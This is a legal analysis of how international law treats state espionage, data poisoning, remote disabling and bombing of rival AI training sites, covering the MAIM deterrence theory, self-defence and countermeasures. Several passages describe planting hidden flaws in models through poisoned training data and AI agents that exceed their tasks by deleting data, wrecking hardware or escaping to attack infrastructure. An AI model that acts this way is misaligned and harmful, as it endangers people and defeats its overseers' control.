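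Their test for coercion also causes them difficulty, because the operation they have in mind is meant to slow China's progress in AI, and China could argue that this progress is the kind of prerogative they describe. Limiting the corruption to a few datasets reduces the damage and the chance of discovery but doesn't change the aim. They could reply that delaying one project leaves China free to pursue whatever AI policy it likes. That reply is fair for a small delay but less convincing for A, which wants to prevent B's lead altogether.

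Corn and Jensen point out that states have long used sabotage outside war. In one of their examples, German agents blew up munitions meant for the Allies at Black Tom in New York harbour in 1916, while the United States was neutral. In 1939 a German-American claims commission held Germany liable. That liability came from agreements made after the war, and the agents had used explosives, so we can learn little from the award about corrupting data. A history of secret sabotage also can't show that states think it lawful, because the states that carry it out usually deny doing so.

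A may also be unable to limit the consequences. A hidden flaw stays in the model after the operation, and A doesn't control who uses the model. The company might sell it to a hospital as well as to B's armed forces. If the flaw later injures someone, lawyers will judge the operation by harm A did not plan.

### Whether spying has a special status

Governments often say that espionage does not in itself violate international law. No general treaty bans it, and nearly every state with the means does it. The Tallinn Manual takes the same view but adds that the method of spying may be unlawful, for example if an agent physically damages a server to reach its files. Most national laws make spying a crime, so B could prosecute A's officers if it caught them.

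Victims of spying have helped preserve this position. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders had taken the background records of more than 21 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. Officials suspected China, but a former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the operation "honorable espionage work", and Washington made no public legal claim against China.

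Such restraint is inconclusive evidence that states accept spying. Brazil argued at the July meeting that a state does not consent merely by failing to protest formally. The African Union and Austria deny that calling an intrusion espionage makes it lawful, and Kurosaki believes they are weakening the exception. For now, the safer reading is that copying weights is lawful for a state that follows the effects-based view and unlawful for a state that bans all unauthorised access.

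Kurosaki also argues that stealing weights is worse than stealing records, because weights are the capability itself. He goes too far when he adds that the victim loses the capability, since B's company still has its model and has lost only exclusive possession of it. The theft of a capability also has a partial precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed design information to the Soviet Union, and Britain later imprisoned him. But the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb, whereas a state with suitable chips could run a stolen model at once.

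In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by cyber means to benefit their own companies. This was a political commitment, not a treaty. A similar promise between A and B would matter if A handed the weights to its own developers, but it would not obviously prevent A's military from studying them.

The case for tolerating espionage does not cover sabotage, such as changing a rival's training data rather than only reading it. Corn and Jensen draw a parallel between spying and sabotage because they find no general prohibition of either. But states may tolerate spying because they all do it and because it can reassure them about one another. They have much less reason to tolerate hidden damage to their own systems.

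### Whether Britain and America have left their AI unprotected

Kurosaki mainly argues that these permissive positions disadvantage the states that hold them. Britain calls its AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. In June 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems against cyberattack. Both countries also belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group with 24 signatories by Kurosaki's count, whose members promise to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". But if a rival copied an American or British model, neither government could easily say which rule the rival had broken.

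A state that cannot identify a breach of international law cannot take countermeasures, and a hidden flaw would rarely be urgent enough for a plea of necessity. The state could still impose lawful sanctions, as could its allies under their own laws. It could also bring criminal charges, as the United States has often done against foreign hackers. Kurosaki argues that separate sanctions do not amount to a shared finding that the intrusion was unlawful, which he thinks any stronger joint response would require.

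His argument is strongest for exfiltration and weaker for remote disabling, which Britain could call intervention under the wider view of coercion it put forward in 2022. The American position is also more flexible than he suggests. The phrase "in certain circumstances" commits Washington to very little, so it can call a serious attack on an AI laboratory unlawful without first accepting a general rule. But the phrase also gives other states no basis for knowing where the limit is.

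One of his examples shows a middle course. In 2023 Britain hosted a trial with the United States and Australia in which the three countries retrained AI models on drones in flight. He notes that Britain could not call the poisoning of such a system a violation of sovereignty. But it could if it accepted the Tallinn criteria, under which interference with a governmental function violates sovereignty, because a military system serves national defence. Britain would not have to declare every unauthorised entry unlawful. This would not protect a private developer's weights.

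A rule against all unauthorised access would also limit what Britain and the United States could do. In the invented case, A might have learned about day 60 by entering the company's network, which would itself be unlawful under the strict rule. A state that adopts the rule must either give up a way of checking whether its fears are justified or keep breaking a rule it supports. Kurosaki acknowledges this drawback and argues only that Washington can no longer put off the choice, not that it must adopt the strict rule.

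The rule also might not deter much. China and Russia both champion sovereignty online, and Western governments accuse both of repeated intrusions. Kurosaki points out that a customary rule survives a breach when the state responsible denies it. This explains why the rule could survive such intrusions, but not why a rival would stop copying models. He also sees customary law moving towards the strict view. Statements at the July meeting show wide support for sovereignty in general but no agreement on the threshold, so a lawyer advising A or B should not present Kurosaki's forecast as current law.

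### The UN's voluntary norms and AI facilities

Because the law is so uncertain, states may look to the UN's eleven voluntary norms of 2015, two of which matter most for AI. States reaffirmed the norms last year, according to a UN working group's final report (copy on compliancehub.wiki, 2025).

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, states should not breach their obligations under international law by intentionally damaging such infrastructure or otherwise impairing its use in providing services to the public. The norm is much less useful here because it covers only unlawful acts, and two states that disagree about whether an intrusion is unlawful will also disagree about whether the norm covers it.

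UN experts agreed in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain classed data centres as critical in 2024, and B could do the same with the company's site. Deliberate damage to the site would then fall under the norm if it was also unlawful. If the interference caused no damage, B would need to show that it affected public services. A data centre that runs hospital records or a widely used AI system provides such services, but one that only trains an unfinished model may not provide any yet. The norm doesn't cover copying the weights, because that neither damages the site nor impairs a service.

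Under the supply-chain norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of products and seek to prevent harmful hidden functions. A poisoned model is a good example of a product with such a function, since its buyers would receive a concealed flaw. Training data is plausibly part of the supply chain, although the experts wrote the norm with conventional technology products in mind. The norm also does not expressly forbid states to poison a rival's data.

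### What the UN has done since 2026

The UN now discusses these questions in a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which replaced a working group. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, reports that the Mechanism works in five-year cycles, with one week of plenary meetings and one week of thematic discussions each year. Its first meeting, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*.

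UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) records concern about disruption to data centres, undersea cables and equipment in orbit. At the July plenary, delegates discussed AI mainly as a tool that helps attackers find weaknesses and work faster. There was also a request to avoid repeating talks on AI governance held elsewhere in the UN. This could leave the sabotage of AI projects without a forum, because those talks may treat it as a matter for cybersecurity.

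States disagreed most sharply about binding rules. Russia argued that the voluntary norms should become legal obligations and said a proposed checklist for implementing them was inadequate. China and Iran also favour discussing new binding rules. South Korea, Ireland and Ukraine want states to clarify existing law first, and Kiribati said that small countries need more legal staff before they can judge whether the law has gaps. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reports that most Western states, led by the United States, want any new rules to be voluntary. China has also added "digital sovereignty" to its long-standing principle of cyber sovereignty, according to its Foreign Ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026).

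Russia and China also object to technology companies working with armed forces. Kommersant reports that Russia wants the "militarisation of the private sector" listed on the agenda as a threat. If that view gained support, B might find it harder to present its company as a civilian business that other states should leave alone.

Many specialists who could explain how AI facilities work are absent from the UN talks on cyber rules. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Russia objected to 43 of them. A single state can block an organisation by objecting, and it need not give a reason.

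The July plenary did not decide whether AI facilities count as critical infrastructure. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the thematic groups meet from December 7 to 11. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure. The 33 states that want to discuss sovereignty and intervention have asked for realistic scenarios involving such infrastructure, and gave hospitals, water systems and energy networks as examples.

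## Judging force and pre-emptive strikes on AI projects

If State A bombs the training site, or disables it remotely in a way that ruins the chips, B can accuse A of using force as well as violating sovereignty. A's only realistic defence is that it struck first to protect itself.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The defending state must report its actions to the Council immediately. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. Sending armed bands across a border can be an armed attack, but a minor border incident is not. Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack either, though it may still be an unlawful use of force.

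A state can therefore suffer unlawful force without gaining a right to use force in self-defence. The United States has long disagreed, claiming a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. If B's government shares that view, even a limited strike by A could start a war.

### From a stopped machine to a destroyed site

A missile strike on the site is an easy case. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, lists bombardment with a major effect among the acts that most people accept as armed attacks, along with cyber operations that cause significant damage to property or serious injury. A private company owns the building, but that makes no difference because it stands on B's territory. In March 2026, strikes hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, in what UNIDIR calls the first documented deliberate targeting of commercial data centres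 in a military operation. Those strikes came during wider hostilities, so they are little help in judging when damage in peacetime becomes force.

Remote damage is harder to classify. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) says that whether an act counts as force depends on its effects, regardless of the weapon used. Physical damage can clearly be force. A growing number of governments, including New Zealand, Costa Rica and Ireland, accept that non-physical harm to networks or data can be too, if it is comparable to harm from a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would include severe economic harm, such as that from an attack that destabilises a country's banks. Buchan thinks this goes too far, because the prohibition exists to prevent violence.

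Lawyers also disagree about whether very small uses of force count. Some writers think the ban covers all of them. Buchan prefers a minimum level of seriousness, and uses the African Union's list of factors to judge it: how long the attack lasts, what and where the targets are, what weapons the attacker uses and how much damage follows. On these views, the likely answers for B's site are:

| Effect at B's site | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
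|---|---|---|
| The machines stop and restart within hours | Very unlikely | No |
| The saved copies are gone but the hardware works | Disputed; possible for states that count the loss of data | Unlikely |
| Thousands of chips are ruined remotely and nobody is hurt | Yes, on the usual test | Disputed |
| Missiles destroy the site | Yes | Yes |

### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for ruining chips remotely is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Nobody reported any injuries. The software also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, mostly without harming them. Journalists traced the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither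 government has officially acknowledged it.

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, published in 2013, discussed Stuxnet. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, said the project's lawyers all considered it a use of force. They disagreed over whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought the damage was serious enough, and the manual left open whether self-defence might have justified the operation.

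Governments said much less. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in some centrifuges, but Iran did not invoke Article 51, and other governments avoided giving the operation a legal label. Iran may have wanted to hide the extent of the damage, or may not have been sure who was responsible. Publicly calling something an armed attack also puts a government under pressure to respond. None of these reasons for silence implies that a government thought the operation lawful. As a result, there is little state practice to support or contradict the experts' view.

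B would find it harder to stay silent. Losing the chips of a large training site would probably cost far more than losing 1,000 centrifuges, and the company's customers and investors would soon notice. A should expect most lawyers to call such an operation a use of force, and should prepare for B to call it an armed attack.

### Damage that nobody intended

Suppose A only wants information and sends an AI agent to copy files from the company's site, but the agent wrecks the hardware without being instructed to. Most scholars who have written about intent would say that A has not used force, because A had no hostile intent towards B. On the same view, a state that attacks B and hits a third country by mistake has used force only against B.

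Buchan rejects the requirement of intent. Much of the debate concerns the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which resulted from reliance on an outdated map. Scholars who require intent point out that China did not accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4). Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. This is weak evidence, since diplomats in an angry debate may not use legal terms precisely. Recent government papers on cyber operations give him better evidence. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and Buchan has found no government paper that makes intent a condition. But few of these papers reject such a condition outright, and the United States has named intent as one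 of several relevant factors.

Buchan would ask whether the state caused the damage, not whether it intended to. The damage must be such that it would not have happened without the state's act and a reasonable state could have foreseen it. If a state releases a system without enough testing to predict its behaviour, almost any harm the system does is foreseeable. Buchan discusses an agent that is sent by a state to steal data but decides to delete data or shut down networks. He believed that technology had not yet reached this point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close, although they destroyed nothing, and A could hardly claim now that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

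Under the same test, data poisoning could count as force. Buchan argues that a state which tricks another state's armed drone into hitting the wrong target has caused the resulting force. If state A plants a flaw in a model that it knows state B's armed forces may use, and the flaw kills people months later, A may have used force even though the original operation damaged nothing. If the deaths occur in a hospital that bought the model, the answer depends more on whether A should have expected hospitals to use it.

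Even if unintended damage is force, it may not entitle the victim to strike back. In *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice noted that the United States had not shown that whoever laid one of the mines meant to harm American ships. This suggests that intent matters more for an armed attack than for a breach of Article 2(4). That distinction would also be sensible, because B could demand compensation for an accident without having a right to go to war over it.

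### The theory of mutual sabotage

No state has yet bombed a rival's data centre merely to stop an AI model, but proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect states to threaten such attacks. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the theory in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The theory concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks.

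The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly develop overwhelming weapons and might neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would see its project as a threat to their existence. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become decisive. The developer might also lose control of the resulting system, which would threaten its allies as well.

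Rivals can interfere with large AI projects because the data centres are hard to hide, security at most developers is lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. The proponents describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that each state, knowing what the others could do, would avoid bidding for dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds killing researchers and using nuclear weapons to the list of possible acts, but considers the more extreme ones much less likely.

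The theory takes its name from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear doctrine under which each side deters the other by threatening to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM differs because states would sabotage a project before its owner had attacked anyone. This also makes MAIM much harder to defend legally than nuclear retaliation, because a state that destroys a training site has not yet suffered an armed attack and has to show that one was coming.

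### Objections and replies

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. The United States might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It could also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms and needed few extra chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and verification would reduce it. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does not help A, which has no inspectors in B and must decide with the information it has on day 60.

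Another objection is that red lines are hard to draw for AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual, so a state can keep advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Another critic, David Abecassis, warned that a recursion might be over within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months or years.

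Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would carry out its threat. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might prefer losing the race to risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks make conflict more likely, but they argue that an escalation ladder both sides understand is safer than unplanned pre-emption, because the early, milder steps warn the rival and leave time to negotiate. Those steps would have to be very mild, because if one destroys enough hardware to count as an armed attack, the rival has a legal right to respond with force.

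The attacks might not stop the project, because a rival could rebuild, put its machines underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. A state that did so anyway would reveal its intentions. Their essay does not separately address training spread across many ordinary sites, and AI Frontiers notes that the AI-assisted verification that MAIM's proponents hope will cover decentralised projects does not yet exist.

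### A forecast is not a permission

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper did not make clear whether it was predicting sabotage or recommending it. Delaney's later article makes a forecast and considers separately whether the outcome would be desirable. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China wants to stop it. He personally estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. His estimates put the chance of all three at about 25 percent.

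Neither question is about what states may lawfully do. Even if A is certain to bomb B, the bombing is unlawful unless some rule permits it. Hendrycks and Khoja go beyond prediction when they write that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war" and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate form of self-defence. They give strategic reasons for this and do not discuss the Charter. They also expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, but the ban on aggression is among the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement.

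Threats can be unlawful even if nobody carries them out, which is a problem for MAIM. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. If A announces that it will bomb any site in B where a recursion begins, the announcement itself probably breaches Article 2(4). Buchan adds that placing attack software in another state's networks is not in itself a use of force but may be an unlawful threat. A could threaten sabotage that falls short of force without breaching Article 2(4), although B might call the threat a prohibited intervention.

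### Whether a training run can be an imminent attack

The wording of Article 51 suggests that a state may act in self-defence only after an attack has begun. As Terranova notes, many governments and scholars nevertheless accept self-defence against an imminent attack, though they disagree about what "imminent" means.

The traditional standard comes from the case of the *Caroline*, a private American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the ship. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A clearly fails this test, because it has 60 days before the run ends and its officials are deliberating over at least five options.

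Some governments now use a more flexible test. They ask whether this is the victim's last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. Australia's attorney general endorsed a version of this test in 2017, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records that most of the lawyers who drafted it accepted the test too. This test gives A a better argument, because once the model is finished, the company can store copies in many places, and later strikes may be unable to remove it.

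But the last-window test only determines when a state may act against a coming attack. In the Australian version, the attacker must be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. B's company is committed to finishing a model, and nobody in A knows what B's armed forces would do with it. A government can intend to gain a military lead without having decided to attack anyone. B is free to arm itself unless it has agreed not to, and the Court held in a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda that Article 51 does not allow force beyond its strict limits to protect "perceived security interests".

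A could answer that its survival is at stake, and that superintelligence might let B win without using force. In 1996, the Court could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake. But that question was about which weapons a state may use once it has a right of self-defence, and the Court did not suggest that fear for survival creates that right.

The fear may also be mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, because states have a reason to attack if they merely believe that a rival's AI will let it dominate them. They doubt that the winner would gain complete control over the losers. Delaney points out that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. The Court held in *Oil Platforms* that the requirement of necessity is "strict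 and objective" and leaves the defending state no discretion, so A would have to prove the danger.

A UN panel considered distant dangers of this kind in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. It accepted self-defence against imminent threats. For threats that were serious but not imminent, it concluded that a state should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If B or one of its allies has a veto, however, it could block the authorisation A needs.

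### Necessity and proportionality

Any force in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if peaceful measures would not be enough. A has not yet asked B for assurances or gone to the Security Council, and it might be able to bargain with the chips it holds, which the company wants. A would also have to show that bombing could work. If the company can resume from a saved copy elsewhere, the strike may kill people yet delay the model by only weeks.

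Proportionality limits force to what the defender needs to stop the attack, but that force need not match the attack in kind or size. A single strike at night on an isolated building would be easier to justify than a campaign against B's power grid. This is partly why MAIM's proponents want data centres far from cities. But causing fewer deaths would not give A a right to strike if it otherwise had none.

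### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American attempt to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is useful because states have publicly judged several attacks on nuclear programmes, starting with Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on June 7, 1981.

Israel's argument was much like the one A would make. Israel claimed that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons and that the reactor would soon start operating, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously rejected this argument in Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and found Iraq entitled to redress. Britain's representative said there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity, echoing the *Caroline* standard. The United States voted for the resolution but said it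 found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The American position leaves more room for a pre-emptive strike than the British one.

Reactions in 2025 were much more divided. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and military leadership from June 13, and on June 22 the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. President Macron of France said that the American strikes had no legal basis, and many other governments condemned them. The Council did not adopt a resolution like 487, and the United States would have vetoed one.

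The attack of February 28, 2026 went further. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump named regime change as a goal. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the operation was plainly unlawful. Iran was not attacking either country, the Security Council had not authorised force, and nuclear talks two days earlier had ended with an agreement to continue. In a joint statement, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and did not call the strikes unlawful. Australia's prime minister supported the United States for "acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon".

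The Center for International Policy believes such responses accept that a state may attack a rival over a capability that the attacker judges the rival might develop. That reasoning would cover A's strike on day 60. But allies may stay silent for political reasons, and their silence is weak evidence of a new legal right when other states have objected. The contrast with 1981 mainly shows that some Western governments have become less willing to condemn an ally.

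Even a lawyer who defends the strikes on Iran would find A's case harder to defend. Iran had promised in a treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Israel and Iran had exchanged missile fire in 2024. A and B are at peace, and B's company has broken no agreement. The effects of a nuclear bomb are also well known, while A is unsure what an unfinished model will be able to do.

### When the target is a private company

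A might claim that it has no quarrel with B and is acting only against a dangerous company that B won't stop. Some states, including the United States, claim the right to use force against a non-state group on another state's territory if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. Turkey used similar reasoning to justify its operations in northern Iraq in 1996, and the United States relied on the doctrine when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

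Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have questioned the doctrine, and the Court has not endorsed it. Terranova worries that governments will use it against poor countries that cannot control attackers armed with AI. She would drop the word "unable" so that a state that honestly tries but fails to stop an attack keeps its protection.

Even supporters of the doctrine would have trouble applying it here. It concerns where a state may defend itself against an attack, so it applies only if there is one. The company in B is training a model, and it has neither attacked A nor, as far as A knows, planned to. B also has courts and police who can enter the building, but B has let the training run continue because it sees nothing wrong with it.

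The doctrine would matter more if the company's agents escaped and began destroying A's infrastructure from machines in B. A would then have suffered serious harm, and could ask B to switch the machines off. A would have no need to strike if B agreed and was able to do so, but if B refused, A could present the refusal as unwillingness. Terranova worries that a small country hosting a rented data centre might lack the staff to find the right machines.

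### Legal writing on superintelligence

Little legal writing addresses whether building a superintelligence could justify self-defence, apart from Corn and Jensen's finding on China's AI research. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) argues that international law leaves the pre-war development of disruptive military technology largely unregulated, and he wants new rules to cover it. If he is right about the current law, A cannot easily claim that B's project is unlawful, let alone that it is an attack.

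Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend pre-emptive force against some threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. They discuss AI that advises a state on when to defend itself, and think its calculations could justify acting earlier. A might try to use such a system to predict what B will do with the model. The prediction could improve A's evidence, but if nobody in B has decided to attack, it would not change that.

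The most direct text is *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligence. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Parties could sabotage projects, seize chips or destroy hardware, even in states that had not joined. Except in emergencies, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first. Their actions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and stop once the danger had passed. The treaty's executive council would review each action.

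The draft treaty is a proposal and has no legal force. If states adopted it, they could argue that each member had consented in advance to action on its own territory, although lawyers would dispute whether such open-ended consent was valid. The treaty could not remove non-members' rights, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations would prevail over their obligations under the treaty. The need for such a draft also suggests that existing law does not clearly provide the right set out in it.

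### Judging the bombing option

Given what A knows on day 60, bombing the site would be an unlawful use of force and an armed attack on B. B could respond with necessary and proportionate force and ask its allies to help. A could not rely on the separate plea of necessity either, because that plea does not excuse aggression.

This would not change if the model turned out to be more capable than expected, or if B refused to let inspectors in. If B had broken a treaty limiting training runs, A would have a legal claim against B, but still no right to bomb it.

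Evidence that B had decided to attack would strengthen A's case. Suppose A obtained orders showing that B's armed forces would use the model to disable A's air defences on day 121 and then invade. Governments that accept the last-window test might agree that A could act before day 120 if nothing milder would work. Those that insist on the *Caroline* standard would probably want A to wait until the attack was closer.

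A's position would also be stronger if the attack had already begun. If B were using an earlier version of the model to wreck power stations in A, and directing the attack from the site, A could strike the site in self-defence to stop the attack. Any strike would still have to comply with the law on targets in war.

The Security Council could authorise a strike even if no attack were imminent, and the strike would be lawful within the limits the Council set. Valid consent from B would also make a strike lawful. B might conceivably consent if its company lost control of its model and its government wanted help to shut it down. If B refused help and the model began causing deaths in A, A would probably invoke the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. No international court has yet decided whether software that nobody directs can commit an armed attack.

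## What an injured state may do in return without force

Suppose State A disables the site remotely. On day 61 the run in State B stops, and the company finds its saved copies gone. B's investigators believe that A did it. The chips still work, so few governments would call this an armed attack, and B cannot lawfully respond with force. B can protest, take unfriendly but lawful steps, break one of its own obligations to A as a countermeasure, or plead necessity. The legal risk rises roughly in that order.

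### Protest and retorsion

A protest puts B's view of the law on record and carries almost no legal risk, even if B accuses the wrong state. B should name the rule that A broke and state what B wants, such as payment for the lost computing time. If A had corrupted the data instead, B's most useful demand would be a list of the corrupted material, because the company could then work out which saved copies were clean.

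The next step is retorsion. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, gives the examples of limiting diplomatic contacts, imposing an embargo and withdrawing voluntary aid. B could also refuse visas to A's AI researchers or stop selling computing time to A. B need not prove that A broke the law, or even that A caused the outage. *The plea of necessity*, an article on responses to hostile cyber operations, notes that states usually respond this way.

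Whether a step is retorsion depends on what B has promised. If A's ministries use an AI service run from B and no agreement guarantees them access, B may cut them off at any time. If a treaty guarantees access, cutting them off is a breach that B has to justify. Embargoes raise the same problem. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, several Western countries banned Argentine imports despite their trade obligations, and other states disputed whether a national security exception covered the ban.

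Lawful steps can still lead to losses. The company's next chips are in A's port, and A could respond to an embargo by keeping them there.

### Sanctions and indictments

Governments have often responded to cyber intrusions by freezing the assets of the people involved, banning them from travelling or charging them with crimes. The European Union created a framework for joint responses in 2017 and first used it to impose sanctions in 2020, on six people and three organisations. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, notes that such measures usually count as retorsion. Freezing a state's own assets is riskier because it may breach several obligations at once, and B would then have to defend the freeze as a countermeasure.

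In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. None of them has stood trial. Kurosaki points out that Washington has used sanctions and indictments ever since, including against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that got into critical American infrastructure. In his view, these measures penalize the attacker afterwards but do not protect the target.

It is hard to tell how well these measures work. FireEye, a security company, reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen since mid-2014. The decline began soon after the indictments and more than a year before China agreed not to steal trade secrets for its companies. But China was also reorganising its armed forces, and FireEye thought the decline had several causes. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States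 expelled 35 Russian officials in 2016 over election interference, and 10 more in 2021, partly over the SolarWinds intrusion into government networks. The 2016 expulsions did not prevent that intrusion, though nobody knows how many others they discouraged.

If state A sabotages or seizes state B's AI systems, B can bring criminal charges against A's officers. This would make it harder for them to travel, but it is unlikely to stop A from trying again, and B might have to reveal how it identified them. B could hurt A more by cutting A's AI developers off from chips or computing time, if they cannot easily buy these elsewhere.

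### What a countermeasure requires

Dias (2024) describes countermeasures as one of the few ways states can enforce international law. The injured state must normally give notice and offer talks before taking countermeasures.

The first condition for countermeasures is an earlier wrongful act by A. The second is that B takes them to make A stop the breach and repair the damage. The sabotage is over by day 62, but A still owes reparation, and the Commission accepts countermeasures to obtain it. Otherwise a state could avoid countermeasures by finishing its attack quickly.

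B may not act merely to punish A. Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a response to American breaches of the North American trade agreement, NAFTA. An arbitral tribunal rejected the defence in 2007, partly because Mexico had not adopted the tax to make the United States comply. If B's officials write that they want to hold back A's AI programme until B has caught up, their response will also lack the aim of making A comply.

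Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account how serious the breach was and which rights it affected. A 1978 arbitration concerned France's refusal to let the American airline Pan Am switch aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States had responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted this response because an important principle was at stake, even though Air France may have lost more money than Pan Am. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned a joint dam project, but the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

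By this standard, B might justify delaying a comparable project in A by about 60 days, but not shutting down most of A's computing capacity. B does not have to respond in kind. Ireland says that a state may answer a cyber operation by non-cyber means. However, the Commission considers a response easier to justify if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one.

B may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or break peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may set aside. Even if B suspects that A's embassy directed the sabotage, B may not search the embassy's computers, because diplomatic archives and documents remain inviolable.

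Finally, B should choose measures that allow it, "as far as possible", to resume its obligations later. If B has several lawful and effective options, it should choose one that it can reverse. The Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

### Applying the conditions to AI systems

As of mid-2025, Delerue had found no state that publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure. The assessments below therefore apply the general conditions for countermeasures, without direct precedents. They assume that A committed a wrongful act and that B's response would breach an obligation B owes A.

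| B's response | Can B undo it? | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pause A's guaranteed access to an AI service | Yes, though A loses the use of it meanwhile | Easiest to defend, if hospitals and other vital users keep access |
| Withhold chips that B has agreed to deliver | Mostly, by delivering them later | Defensible if the delay is in proportion to B's loss |
| Interrupt a state-run training run in A but leave the saved copies intact | Mostly, though A cannot recover the lost time | Possible if the interruption is short and causes no physical damage |
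| Corrupt A's model or training data | Only if clean copies survive and A can identify them | Very hard to defend |
| Publish the weights of A's model | No | Almost certainly unlawful as a countermeasure |

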